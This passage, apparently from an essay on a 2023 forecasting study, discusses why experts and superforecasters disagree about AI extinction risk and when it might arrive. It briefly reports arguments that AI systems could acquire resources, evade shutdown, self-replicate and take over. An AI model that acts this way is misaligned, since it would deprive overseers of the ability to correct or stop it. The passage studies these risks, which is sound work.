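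There is also no trend line for extinction. The worried participants in 2023 relied mostly on theory, such as the argument that a system with almost any goal has reason to acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They also compared the arrival of AI to that of humans, who drove many large animals to extinction. The sceptics thought that long chains of reasoning usually fail in a complicated world, and that big changes take time. One cited the fear that computers would fail in 2000.

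Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*, attacks the habit of treating past results as the only real evidence. In his parable, a salesman for a Ponzi scheme points out that every investor so far has received 144% of their money back after two years, and dismisses any doubt about the scheme's finances as mere theory. The parable shows that a good record isn't reassuring when there is a known reason for it to end. But people know how Ponzi schemes fail because many have failed, whereas nobody has seen a superintelligence take over, so the reason for expecting AI's record to end is itself in dispute.

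The 2023 forecasts partly support the idea that the two sides want different kinds of evidence. If most people who had thought carefully about the alignment problem agreed on a theoretical solution, the median worried participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 2%, and the median sceptic's would not change. A finding that real systems can replicate and evade shutdown would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold.

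That tenfold increase only takes the median sceptic's estimate to 1%, while the median worried participant would still be at 25%, so sceptics would remain far less worried than their opponents even after seeing the demonstration they asked for. Some sceptics may have imagined a model that barely passed the test, as one did explicitly, and a more alarming result might move them further. METR (2025) later worked with the institute on a pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters, because people still disagreed about what measurements of AI's ability to do AI research implied.

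The worried participants also used past frequencies. One lowered their estimate from 22.9% to 17.5% after learning that other human species had fared less badly after *Homo sapiens* appeared than they had thought. Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill a species that has lasted hundreds of thousands of years, or that this species could live safely alongside something much cleverer.

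Much of the disagreement was about timing. The researchers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, or very low human well-being. The median probability of such an outcome within the next thousand years was 40% among the worried participants and 30% among the sceptics, a result that 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) also highlighted. But for the period before 2100, the worried group put the probability at 35% and the sceptics put it at 7.6%. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median worried participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450.

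The sceptics expected robots to lag behind software, companies to adopt AI slowly, and people to use the delay to make AI safe. Cowen and Hanson make similar arguments. If AI gains power over the world centuries earlier than the sceptics expected, some of the danger they placed after 2100 belongs in this century, and people will have less time to deal with it.
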